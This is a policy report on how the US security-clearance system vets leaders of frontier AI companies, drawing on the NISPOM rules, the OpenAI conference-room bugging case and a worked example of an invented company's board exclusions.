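# Vetting executives, board members and key management of frontier AI companies

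## Who runs a frontier AI company, and when the US government vets company leaders

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known examples outside China are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Much of such a company's value lies in its model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, because anyone who copies them has the model. Governments have an interest in vetting the people who can access the weights, which means officially checking their background, ties and conduct. Proposals to vet staff at AI companies usually start with the engineers and administrators who handle the weights.

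A scheme that vets people with access to model weights often leaves out the people who run the company. A chief executive or director may never open a weights file, yet may set the security budget, overrule the head of security, choose the country for the next data centre, or negotiate with a foreign state's investment fund. Should a government vet these people too, and what would it gain? The United States already vets the leaders of some companies because those companies handle classified information, a reason unrelated to AI.

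### Layers of control

Several groups share control over a frontier developer, and the mix differs between companies. Founders and executives make the daily decisions, including how much to spend on security and how much delay to accept for it, who leads the security team, who gets exceptions to its rules, when to release a model, and on what terms to deal with governments. Chief executives sometimes negotiate those terms themselves. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with a Pentagon under secretary over military uses of the company's model, Claude. In February he also met Pete Hegseth, the head of the department. None of these talks required access to the model's weights. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California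 in the lawsuit that followed, describes the exchanges.

Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve large financings, and can demand to see audits and reports of breaches. Their legal duties vary. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), from the same lawsuit, notes that Delaware law lets the board of such a company weigh safety and social effects as well as profit. OpenAI's main company is also a public benefit corporation.

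At some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, a nonprofit foundation or a trust has a say in choosing the directors. A trustee may know little about daily operations but can still affect security policy, because new directors can appoint a chief executive who changes it. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are part of listed companies whose founders hold shares with extra votes.

Large investors provide money and often computing power. They may have a board seat, a right to attend board meetings without voting, or a contractual right to information. They can also attach conditions to their money, such as where the company builds or which cloud it uses. Some rent the company the computers on which it trains and runs its models, so the model weights are stored in an investor's data centre.

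### Two kinds of clearance

The US government has to make two separate decisions before anyone at a private US company may read a classified document. A personnel clearance is a decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information. Investigators look into the person's record, finances and foreign contacts, and officials weigh the findings under thirteen adjudicative guidelines, which cover topics from allegiance to use of information technology. A facility clearance, officially an "entity eligibility determination", is the equivalent decision about a company rather than its building. Storing classified papers on the premises requires a further decision.

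The rules for contractors are in the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM), Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, oversees most contractors through its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which clears companies and inspects them afterwards.

*Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (32 CFR 117.9) sets the conditions a company must meet to be cleared. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful business conduct. It must not be under foreign ownership, control or influence so strong that clearing it would go against the national interest. The senior management official, who is responsible for the company's management and operations, the facility security officer and the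 official in charge of the insider-threat programme must each hold a personal clearance, though one person may fill more than one of these roles. The agency can require other leaders to be cleared too, and can let some go without a clearance.

Whether any of this applies to an AI company depends most on whether the company needs access to classified information to meet a legitimate requirement of the US or a foreign government. The company cannot apply for itself, so a government customer or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. The sponsor can do this at any stage of a contract when the company needs that access, including bidding. The company then submits its documents, names its officials and requests investigations of them.

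The government therefore vets a company's leaders only as a result of a purchase that requires access to classified information. Training a model, however capable, does not trigger any requirement in Part 117. A company that sells only to consumers and ordinary businesses can have a chief executive whom no federal official has ever checked, and that chief executive could not volunteer for a clearance. A company must also continue to need access to keep its clearance. Once the need ends, the agency may end the clearance administratively, which also ends the duty to have cleared leaders.

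A cleared company must protect the government's classified information. The weights of a commercial model are the company's own property and normally unclassified, so a developer could comply fully with Part 117 and still protect its weights poorly.

The White House has begun to deal directly with the heads of AI companies on model security, outside this system. In April 2026, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the chief executives of major AI and technology companies about it, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. A later presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directs the National Security Agency to build security partnerships with willing companies, which Horizon says could include help with personnel vetting.

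### Which developers have clearances

Public information is patchy, partly because the regulation bars contractors from using their facility clearances for advertising or promotion. They may advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance, so job ads are among the few clues available to outsiders.

Anthropic's position is the best documented because the company went to court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that DCSA granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The clearance belongs to Anthropic PBC, the main company, rather than a subsidiary set up for government work. By the end of that process, DCSA must have cleared whoever Anthropic had named as its senior management official, who is often but not always the chief executive. In March 2026 Anthropic stated that the facility clearance and its employees' clearances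 were still in place.

In February, after Anthropic refused to allow the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The district court held in August that the designation was unlawful. But the Pentagon had issued a second designation under a separate statute, and challenges under that statute go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. That court sided with the Pentagon on 25 September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The vote was two to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other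 suppliers by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

None of this automatically cancels a facility clearance, which under section 117.9 stays in effect until the agency terminates or revokes it. The agency can revoke a clearance only if the contractor is unable or unwilling to protect classified information or follow the security rules. To terminate one, it need only show that the contractor no longer needs access, which is easier when the largest customer has left. In August the government was still discussing work on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, so some need may remain. It is unclear from the court documents whether the clearance is in force at the end of 2026.

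OpenAI does classified work. On 27 February 2026, it signed an agreement that opened the military's classified networks to its models, as The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) recounts. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) promises cleared engineers working alongside the government and cleared safety researchers "in the loop". When vetting is based on access, it tends to cover people like these, who work closely with the technology.

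OpenAI's recruitment notices suggest that it holds a facility clearance. In its *Personnel Security Specialist* notice, OpenAI describes an Industrial Security team that manages employees' clearances and asks applicants to understand the NISPOM. For a more senior security post, it asks for expert knowledge of 32 CFR Part 117 and for support during federal inspections. The clearance is still an inference, as neither the February announcement nor the specialist's job description states that OpenAI holds one.

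It is also uncertain which OpenAI company would hold it. The Pentagon's first agreement, a June 2025 prototype deal worth up to $200 million, went to OpenAI Public Sector, DefenseScoop reported at the time. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, gives the company's full name as OpenAI Public Sector LLC and shows that the deal's end date has been extended to June 2027. But OpenAI Group PBC was the signatory in a further round of deals that the Pentagon announced in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026).

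This difference can determine whom the government vets. Under section 117.9, the agency processes a parent and its subsidiary separately. If it decides that the parent needs a clearance, the parent must hold one at least as high as the subsidiary's. Otherwise, the government may vet only the officers of a small government-sales subsidiary, and not the parent's board, which controls the model weights and the security budget.

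Google and xAI received prototype agreements of the same size in 2025, alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, according to contract papers obtained under freedom-of-information law and described in Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Google Public Sector, the company's arm for government business, commented publicly on Google's award in Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). For the May 2026 round, SiliconANGLE names Google LLC and SpaceX. Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026) places the new contracts in classified settings and names xAI instead of SpaceX. Elon Musk leads both companies. Meta is in neither round. A contract for classified work implies that some company in the arrangement is cleared, but it does not show which member of a corporate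 group holds the clearance or whose background officials examined.

Sometimes a company other than the developer holds the clearance. Claude entered classified systems from 2024 through partnerships with other national security contractors, and Microsoft won approval at the highest classification level for cloud services built on OpenAI's models before OpenAI had its own Pentagon agreement. In March 2026 Amazon's cloud business agreed to sell OpenAI's products to government customers for classified and unclassified work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Teams With AWS to Strengthen Government Partnerships*. When a frontier model runs on a classified network under another company's clearance, the government has vetted that company's leaders rather than the developer's.

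### Three reasons to vet a leader

Calls to vet leaders usually mix three different worries, and vetting does not answer them equally well.

The most obvious risk is that a leader could knowingly serve a foreign state by passing on plans, placing its people in sensitive posts or deliberately keeping security weak. Background investigations exist largely to catch this, and they look for hidden ties, divided allegiance and unexplained money. A single check can't catch someone whom a foreign service recruits five years later. Continued checking may, but its record is mixed. Aldrich Ames spied for Moscow from inside the CIA for nearly a decade while holding a valid clearance.

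A loyal leader can also be deceived, hacked or coerced. An intelligence officer may pose as an investor, a hostile service may break into a phone during a trip abroad, or someone may threaten a relative who lives under a foreign government. Vetting helps against coercion because investigators look for things that give others a hold over a person, such as debts, concealed conduct and close family abroad. People with clearances must also report foreign contacts and travel. Vetting does much less against deception, because an honest person who is about to be fooled has nothing suspicious in their background. Good briefings, secure devices and a second person's approval for risky decisions probably protect the company better than any investigation.

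The hardest case for vetting is a chief executive who accepts weaker security terms because a foreign government offers capital, electricity or a large market, or threatens to withdraw them. The decision can be lawful, open and sincerely meant to help the company. A background check would find little, because the pressure acts on the company's interests and would affect the next chief executive in the same way. Remedies have to address the company itself, through limits on foreign ownership, directors whom the US government approves, or review of the investment. Section 117.9 treats foreign ownership, control or influence as a separate condition from the officials' clearances, so a company whose leaders are all cleared can still fail it. But that condition, too, applies only once a sponsor has put the company forward for classified work.

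## Why foreign intelligence services target leaders who have no access to model weights

A thief who wants a company's model weights needs to know which computers hold them, who guards those computers and when the protection will change. Senior people discuss all of this in meetings. Foreign governments also want information that has little to do with the weights, such as the lowest price a company would accept for a stake in itself, or what it has promised the Pentagon. An executive or director may be the best source for both kinds of information.

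In October 2026, the US Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with bugging an executive conference room. Leaders' meetings there often covered proprietary research, product plans and possible business deals, according to the department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). They also covered non-public information about OpenAI's technical progress, its dealings with governments and its commercial relationships.

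### What leaders know and can do

People who approve a security budget see the problems it is meant to fix, including the results of test break-ins and the repairs put off until next year. This information would show a thief which defences to avoid and which will stay weak for another year. Plans for improvement are useful too. In August 2026 a senior OpenAI executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure, according to a source in a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). An intruder who heard about this at the time would have known to act before security improved. Such information is less useful to a rival negotiator, although an investor who learns of an unannounced breach could ask for a lower price.

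Knowing a release date helps a thief because, before a launch, companies copy the new model to more data centres, cloud partners prepare to run it and outside testers get early access. This creates more places to break into and more busy people to fool. A competing lab can use the date to time its own launch. If a government's hackers learn that a coming model is very good at finding software flaws, they can hurry to use the flaws they have been saving before the model finds them.

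Knowing a company's negotiating position on data centres or investment mostly helps the other party to the negotiation. In an invented example, a developer would pay up to $12 billion for a data centre abroad, and the host country would accept as little as $8 billion. If neither side knows the other's limit, they will probably settle somewhere in between. If the host has overheard the developer's executives agree on $12 billion, it can hold out for $11.9 billion. It could also accept a lower price in exchange for a promise to keep the newest models in the local data centre, which would make them easier to steal.

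Leaders also know how the company stands with its own government. Probably only a few people at Anthropic knew exactly where its talks with the Pentagon stood in February 2026. From one of them, a foreign state could have learned which military uses of Claude the Pentagon wanted and that the company was about to lose a major customer, in time to prepare an offer. A foreign service that is already stealing from a company would most want to know whether the authorities have noticed. If the FBI suspects an intrusion, it may tell only the chief executive and the head of security. A service that hears of the warning can withdraw or change its methods.

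A leader's influence over staff is also useful to a foreign service. Executives recommend people for jobs, invite visitors, choose suppliers and ask for exceptions to rules, and staff tend to go along with them. The service can exploit this without recruiting the executive, either by sending a plausible job candidate whom the executive will like or by imitating the executive convincingly on the phone. Recordings of private meetings would help with the imitation, since they capture the executive's voice and the project names and nicknames that a stranger would get wrong.

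### The recording device at OpenAI

On or about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that the device had been there since about 28 September and found that its contents were encrypted. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, an offence that carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty, and everything that follows about his conduct is an allegation.

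The complaint relies partly on security camera footage. The Justice Department said the footage showed Alfozan near the room on several dates before the recorder was found, although he had no authority to enter the room or join meetings there. On 5 October, after OpenAI had found the recorder, he allegedly went into the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day he left a bag in another room, and security staff who opened it found his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which cites the department's announcement.

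Prosecutors also cite questions that Alfozan allegedly asked a workplace tool about OpenAI's buildings, room capacities and calendars, and about where leaders met outside partners. According to Bot Mutiny, the BBC dated these questions from 17 August to 16 September. Between 24 and 30 September, someone using a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife asked how to build, install and conceal a recorder. Prosecutors tie the account to him because it shared several identifiers with his own.

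Some of the alleged searches concerned Saudi Arabia. According to a court filing that Reuters described, Alfozan used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to look for internal documents about executives visiting the country. He allegedly also searched for which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. This information would help someone prepare for those meetings or approach the people who attend them, but it isn't needed to copy model weights. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication "at this time" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

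When they argued against bail, prosecutors also said Alfozan had exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture in the kingdom. In May 2026 this person allegedly wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) reports the exchange, citing WIRED. The government's filing said he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to the AFP report *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (Al-Monitor, 2026).

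### Detention, bond and the defence

On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan to stay in jail as a flight risk. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had written offering to pay his full bail, whatever the amount, and Tse compared the letter to a blank cheque. Prosecutors said Alfozan had planned to fly to Riyadh on 12 October with his wife and baby son on one-way tickets. After his arrest, his wife and son left without him on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had bought, according to the prosecutors' account in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

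Alfozan's lawyers say the military official is his wife's brother-in-law, and that she left because of a visa problem and plans to come back to support him, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which cites the Wall Street Journal. They also argued in court that Alfozan was a green card holder, weeks away from US citizenship, who wanted to stay, according to 凤凰网's *美法官裁定OpenAI窃听案嫌犯阿尔福赞存在潜逃风险不得保释* (2026), which draws on the same newspaper. One of the lawyers, William Pernik, told the BBC that the allegations seemed wholly out of character and that the defence would investigate who was responsible.

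On 17 November, US District Judge Vince Chhabria set the trial for 20 January 2027 and said he was worried that the defence was not receiving all the evidence it should. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) also reports a smaller dispute over whether the defence may use Anthropic's Claude to review the evidence.

The defence then asked again for Alfozan's release, saying prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly treated their investigation as finished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). On 24 November Judge Tse sided with the defence. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi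 ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Tse set a bond of $1 million, ordered an ankle monitor and confined Alfozan to Northern California. Alfozan was to provide half the bond and three old friends were to guarantee the rest, according to an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, arguing that his Saudi ties still gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives the hearing date as 3 December. The most serious new claim is in *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), from Focal News, a small local outlet. It says investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings, at least one of them with representatives of a foreign government, and AI-made transcripts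 sorted by date and content. This account needs some caution because it also says the device was planted on 5 October, several days after the Justice Department says OpenAI found it. His lawyer says he has complied with every release condition and will not flee.

The public evidence of the recording is much stronger than the evidence of who, if anyone, was meant to receive it. A conviction on the present charge would not settle who the recipient was, because prosecutors do not have to prove a foreign sponsor. The case is therefore good evidence that executive meetings are worth bugging, but weaker evidence that an intelligence service bugged one.

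### Other espionage against AI and technology companies

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a long Financial Times article from late November on state spying against the largest technology companies. It discusses the OpenAI bug alongside the prosecution of a Russian for allegedly stalking staff at Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence contracts, and an affair at the chipmaker Nvidia. The Palantir case suggests that a hostile state may go after a person physically. The chief executive of Strider, a company that sells intelligence on such threats, says states now target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Strider has a commercial interest in that worry, but companies' spending suggests they share it.

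OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as head of corporate security. It has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices and separated private meeting rooms from public ones, with different access rules. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for internal risks, and its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

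Meta's rule is the most relevant to leaders. Its Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. A spy who compromises a senior vice-president therefore does not automatically gain access to the lab. The rule does little to protect what leaders learn in their own meetings about money, strategy and governments.

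In the filing for its share offering in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had been, and expected to remain, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", and that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. Companies list even remote risks in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning about what might happen is weak evidence. The statement about false identities is stronger evidence because it describes something that had already happened. Neither warning singles out executives, but an executive's recommendation would help a false applicant get hired, and an executive is an obvious person to pressure.

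### Official advice on phones, travel and approaches

The US government publishes security advice for likely targets, though it wrote little of it with AI companies in mind. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers had broken into several US telephone companies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* for senior government and political figures. The agency told them to assume that others could intercept their mobile communications, and advised them to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, stop receiving login codes by text message, and turn on Lockdown Mode on iPhones, which switches off features that attackers often exploit. The same advice would suit the head of an AI company equally well.

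The FBI advises business travellers to leave behind any device they can do without, clear sensitive data from the rest and never leave them unattended. It also warns them about new acquaintances who ask probing questions. In July 2024 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which coordinates US work against foreign spying, warned start-ups that foreign actors use investment to get at sensitive technology. The warning signs it listed include complicated ownership that hides the source of the money and requests for proprietary data before a deal. The Five Eyes partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) advise technology companies to give someone at board level responsibility for security.

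Section 117.12 of the NISPOM requires a company with a facility clearance to brief employees on counterintelligence before they first see classified information and to repeat security training every year. DCSA counterintelligence agents also work with cleared companies and warn them about the methods that foreign services are using. But the briefing and training requirements cover only people with clearances. A director whom the company has formally excluded from classified information may receive neither the training nor the warnings, and a company that does no classified work does not have to brief anyone.

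Clearance also affects the quality of briefings. FBI field offices will brief companies that have no clearance, but they generally have to keep to unclassified material, usually a description of common methods. A cleared chief executive can hear which service has shown an interest in the company and how the government knows. Agencies sometimes arrange a single classified briefing for an uncleared executive, at their discretion.

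### Would vetting have helped?

The OpenAI case is a poor argument for vetting executives because they were the alleged victims. Even if the government had investigated every officer and director, the recorder would still have been behind the television.

The Alfozan case is only a slightly better argument for vetting engineers. A US personnel clearance normally requires citizenship, so requiring every engineer to hold one would have excluded Alfozan because he was not a citizen, along with many other AI researchers who have done nothing wrong. His lawyers say he would have become a citizen within weeks anyway. An investigation might have found the royal correspondent, since the alleged messages began in 2025, the year he was hired. But discussing a job in one's home country is legal, and an investigator would have had to decide how much it mattered. Later contacts would have come to light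 only if he reported them or someone else noticed.

Ordinary security looks more promising. OpenAI could disable the USB ports on televisions in executive rooms, log who enters and search the rooms before sensitive meetings. OpenAI estimates that its staff found the device about two days after it was installed. If prosecutors are right that there were dozens of recordings, some of the recording probably went unnoticed for longer. The internal search tool deserves as much attention as the room. A member of the product team rarely needs to know who will be meeting Saudi ministers, and a company can stop its AI tools from answering such questions.

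The table sorts the main protections by the threat they address and by who can provide them.

| Protection | What it helps against | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterintelligence briefing | False investors, flattering job offers, probing questions | Company or FBI; classified detail usually needs a clearance |
| Clean devices and travel rules | Hacked phones, searches of hotel rooms | Company |
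| Room searches and disabled ports | Hidden recorders | Company |
| Limits on calendars and internal search | Staff who look up leaders' movements and meetings | Company |
| A second person's approval | Impersonation, a deceived or pressured executive | Company, if the executive cannot waive it |
| Background investigation with access to government records | Concealed ties, debts or past contact with a foreign service | Government |
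| Reporting duties backed by loss of clearance | New foreign contacts after appointment | Government |

A company can provide most of the protection a targeted leader needs without any vetting, and it could start immediately. This protection is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on doubting the leader's loyalty. But security rules are tiresome for people who travel constantly and rely heavily on their phones, and a chief executive can usually decline to follow them.

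Vetting is meant to identify leaders who are themselves a security risk. A company can check a candidate's employment history, court records and public business interests, but it cannot check intelligence files for signs that a foreign service has already contacted the candidate. It also cannot deter lying as strongly as the government can, since a false answer on a federal clearance form can be a crime.

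Independent vetting matters even more for leaders than for engineers. OpenAI's security staff could open an engineer's bag, and the company could dismiss the engineer, but it is much harder to imagine them opening the chief executive's bag. A head of security who suspects the chief executive has to go to a board whose members may owe their seats to that executive, with only the information the company itself can gather. An outside investigator has neither problem. This reason for vetting leaders does not apply to engineers, and it would hold even without any past cases of covert recording.

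## Which company leaders must be cleared, and which can be excluded

When a company takes on classified work, the US government investigates a few of its leaders, who must hold personnel clearances. Most of the others can stay uncleared, without a federal background investigation, if the board passes a resolution excluding them from classified information.

Corvane, an invented company, trains frontier models and wants a Top Secret contract with a defence agency, which has agreed to sponsor it for a facility clearance. Its board has nine members: the chief executive, an independent chair, a vice-chair who presides when the chair is away, two directors who are not US citizens (a British computer scientist and a Singaporean partner in a venture fund), and four other Americans. A large investor also sends a non-voting observer, who receives the board papers.

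### Three officials who must hold a clearance

The eCFR's *Procedures*, the government's online text of section 117.7, sets out the duties of the three officials who always need a clearance. The facility security officer supervises the protection of classified material. The insider threat programme senior official runs the company's effort to detect employees who might leak or steal it. The senior management official is responsible for the whole operation. All three must be US citizens, except in unusual circumstances, and their clearances must be as high as the company's own, which is Top Secret at Corvane. Corvane's industrial security manager holds the first two jobs. A company that processes classified information on its own computers must also appoint a cleared manager for those systems, but this person need not be on the list of company leaders.

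The senior management official appoints the other two in writing, stays fully informed about classified operations and makes decisions based on classified threat reports. Once a year, this official must certify to the government that the company has inspected its own security programme and corrected any problems it found. The official must also remain accountable for the facility's management and operations, and may not delegate that accountability to a subordinate. The Pentagon added to these duties in 2021, when it turned the NISPOM from departmental policy into federal law. DCSA has since signalled that it will hold senior officials to them, according to *NISPOM Creates New Requirements for Senior Management Officials*, a note for contractors from the law firm Blank Rome.

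The senior management official must have the ultimate responsibility and authority to direct whatever the facility needs to do to protect classified information, so a company cannot satisfy the rule by giving the title to whichever manager is easiest to clear. This test is in the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5220.32 Volume 1* (2018), a manual for the government staff who run the programme. The Department of the Air Force's *National Industrial Security Program* reprints the manual word for word as binding on its own personnel. Normally the board appoints this official, who reports directly to it. DCSA checks the company's structure and governing documents to see who actually meets the test. In most corporations the chief executive and the president hold the highest day-to-day authority and must have clearances, as DCSA's *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2021) explains to companies entering the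 process. Corvane has no president, so it names its chief executive.

### The list of key management personnel

The company puts the three officials on a list of key management personnel and submits it to DCSA, which must agree to it. Under section 117.7 the company must add any other official who holds "majority interest or stock" in it, or who has direct or indirect authority to influence or decide matters affecting its management, operations or classified contracts.

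The phrase about stock is awkward for a start-up. If "majority" applies only to "interest", any official who owns a single share belongs on the list. The Department of Energy's official definition, *Key Management Personnel*, has almost the same wording and the same ambiguity. In practice, DCSA has relaxed its approach. In its *Facility Clearance (FCL) Orientation Handbook* (2020), DCSA told corporations to list every individual shareholder, but under the 2021 edition they must list their directors and officers and may list their shareholders.

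Corvane therefore lists all nine directors, along with its chief operating officer, finance chief and corporate secretary, and DCSA decides who needs a clearance. The chief executive needs one as senior management official. The chair also needs one. Section 117.7 doesn't mention chairs, but the Pentagon's manual requires DCSA to clear the chair of a corporation's board, and DCSA's handbooks repeat the requirement without exceptions. The vice-chair needs a clearance because she can take the chair's place. The chief operating officer will supervise the classified project and needs to read the documents, so he gets a clearance for his work, and Corvane must record that reason.

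That makes five people, including the industrial security manager. Each completes the long federal background questionnaire and gives fingerprints. Under the 2020 timetable, Corvane has 20 days from DCSA's welcome email to submit its company documents and 45 days to submit the questionnaires. DCSA can grant an interim facility clearance once these leaders have interim clearances, but it can't grant the final one until every leader it requires to be cleared has a final clearance.

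Corvane supplies the full names and positions of the people it hopes to exclude, but doesn't have to provide their Social Security numbers. An excluded director could sit on the board for ten years without the government checking anything about them through this process.

The observer is a harder case because the handbooks mention directors and officers, and an observer is neither. But someone who speaks at every board meeting on behalf of a major investor may well have indirect authority to influence management, and section 117.7 is broad enough to cover that. DCSA could ask Corvane to list the observer and exclude them. Either way, the board has to keep classified information out of the papers it circulates and any meeting the observer attends.

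### What an exclusion resolution certifies

The board must make two statements about each leader it excludes, using wording supplied by section 117.7. The first is that the named person will not need or receive classified information and that the company can effectively keep it from them. The second is that the person does not hold a position from which they could harm the company's policies or practices in carrying out classified contracts. A second version of the resolution lets a company clear a leader for Secret information, for example, while excluding them from Top Secret.

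DCSA would probably accept both statements for Corvane's four ordinary American directors. According to its handbook, corporate secretaries, treasurers and directors other than the chair typically lack the authority that would prevent exclusion. The local DCSA representative makes the final decision after studying the whole corporation.

As non-citizens, the two foreign directors cannot get clearances. The manual lets them keep their seats if foreign influence over the company is not too strong and the board excludes them with both statements. Neither could later become senior management official. Their presence also has to be considered alongside the company's other foreign ties, which it declares on the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests. Since May 2025 this form has had a supplement for key managers who hold roles with foreign entities, according to the law firm Squire Patton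 Boggs. The supplement appears to apply to Americans too. If one of the four American directors also sat on the board of a German manufacturer, Corvane would have to consider the supplement for her, even if it had excluded her from classified information.

The second statement is much easier to defend for one director than for six. Corvane has excluded the two foreign directors and the four Americans. Together they make up two-thirds of the board, so by simple majority they could dismiss the cleared chief executive, choose a successor or vote down the security budget. In the 2020 handbook, DCSA includes selecting and evaluating the chief executive and approving the chief executive's pay in a director's role. But the resolution is about what each person's position allows, and one vote in nine gives a director little power. DCSA seems aware of the problem at universities, whose trustees often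 run the institution's business affairs. The handbook warns that at universities "a chairman or quorum may need to be cleared", but its guidance for corporations contains no such warning.

Excluded directors should still learn, at least in unclassified terms, where the security programme is weak. The senior management official must state in the annual certification that the other key managers have been briefed on the results of the self-inspection, and section 117.7 does not limit this briefing to managers with clearances.

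The same rules apply to Anthropic, whose clearance is held by its main company, Anthropic PBC. Every director of Anthropic PBC should be on a list at DCSA, and the chair should have a clearance. DCSA will have either required a clearance for each of the other directors or accepted an exclusion, but the public record does not show which.

### A new chief executive waits for a decision

Two years after Corvane gets its facility clearance, its chief executive retires, and the board promotes the chief scientist, an American co-founder who owns part of a family business abroad. She takes the retiring executive's board seat and is the obvious choice for senior management official, but she has never held a clearance, and an investigation will take months.

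Temporary exclusion deals with this gap. Under section 117.9 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a company whose circumstances have changed may temporarily exclude a senior management official, or another leader who needs a clearance, while the government decides on that person's clearance. The board passes a resolution and sends DCSA a copy. A cleared employee must be able to carry out the excluded leader's security duties in the meantime. At Corvane, the chief operating officer can do this. A company cannot temporarily exclude its facility security officer or insider threat official, because someone with a clearance must always hold those jobs.

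The temporary resolution contains only the first statement, about access. The second would make no sense, since a new chief executive plainly holds a position from which she could affect classified work. Even the first is hard to reconcile with her role, because the board has to certify that she "will not require" classified information, while a senior management official is supposed to stay fully informed about classified operations. The rule allows this contradiction temporarily so that companies can change leaders without stopping work.

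Section 117.9 sets no time limit on the exclusion and lets the supervising agency decide how long it lasts. Under the Pentagon's manual, DCSA should obtain the exclusion document if it doesn't expect the new leader to be cleared within 30 days. In the meantime she runs Corvane, and her exclusion doesn't stop her from reorganising the security department or agreeing to a data centre abroad.

### If the government refuses the clearance

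Suppose officials refuse her a clearance because they think the family business gives a foreign government leverage over her. Temporary exclusion applies only while the decision is pending, so Corvane can no longer rely on it. Under the manual, the facility clearance is at risk unless the company immediately removes her from her official position and formally excludes her from classified information. DCSA then considers how serious the concerns are, what the company has done to end her authority and influence over its operations, and how thoroughly it has cut her off from classified information.

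The simplest remedy is for the board to appoint someone else as chief executive and let her return to research. But that may not be enough if she also holds most of the voting shares, because she could then replace the board. Under the manual, DCSA is to require clearances from shareholders who exercise management authority over the facility, and the 2021 handbook has a similar warning about shareholders with significant control. A founder with that much voting power might have to give up some of it, perhaps by putting someone else in control of the shares.

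Corvane could consider keeping her as chief executive and naming the chief operating officer, who already has a Top Secret clearance and knows the project, as senior management official. Section 117.7 does not require the senior management official to be the chief executive. But he reports to her, and she can overrule or dismiss him. Under the manual, a subordinate cannot acquire the role's accountability by delegation.

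The board could try to give him real authority by appointing him itself, having him report directly to the directors, and giving him the final say over everything needed to protect classified information. It would then have to exclude the chief executive, and the second statement would be very hard to make because she would still control pay, hiring and the overall budget, including for the people who work on the contract. DCSA usually holds that a chief executive must have a clearance, so it would probably reject Corvane's plan unless the company's governing documents had taken most of those powers away from her.

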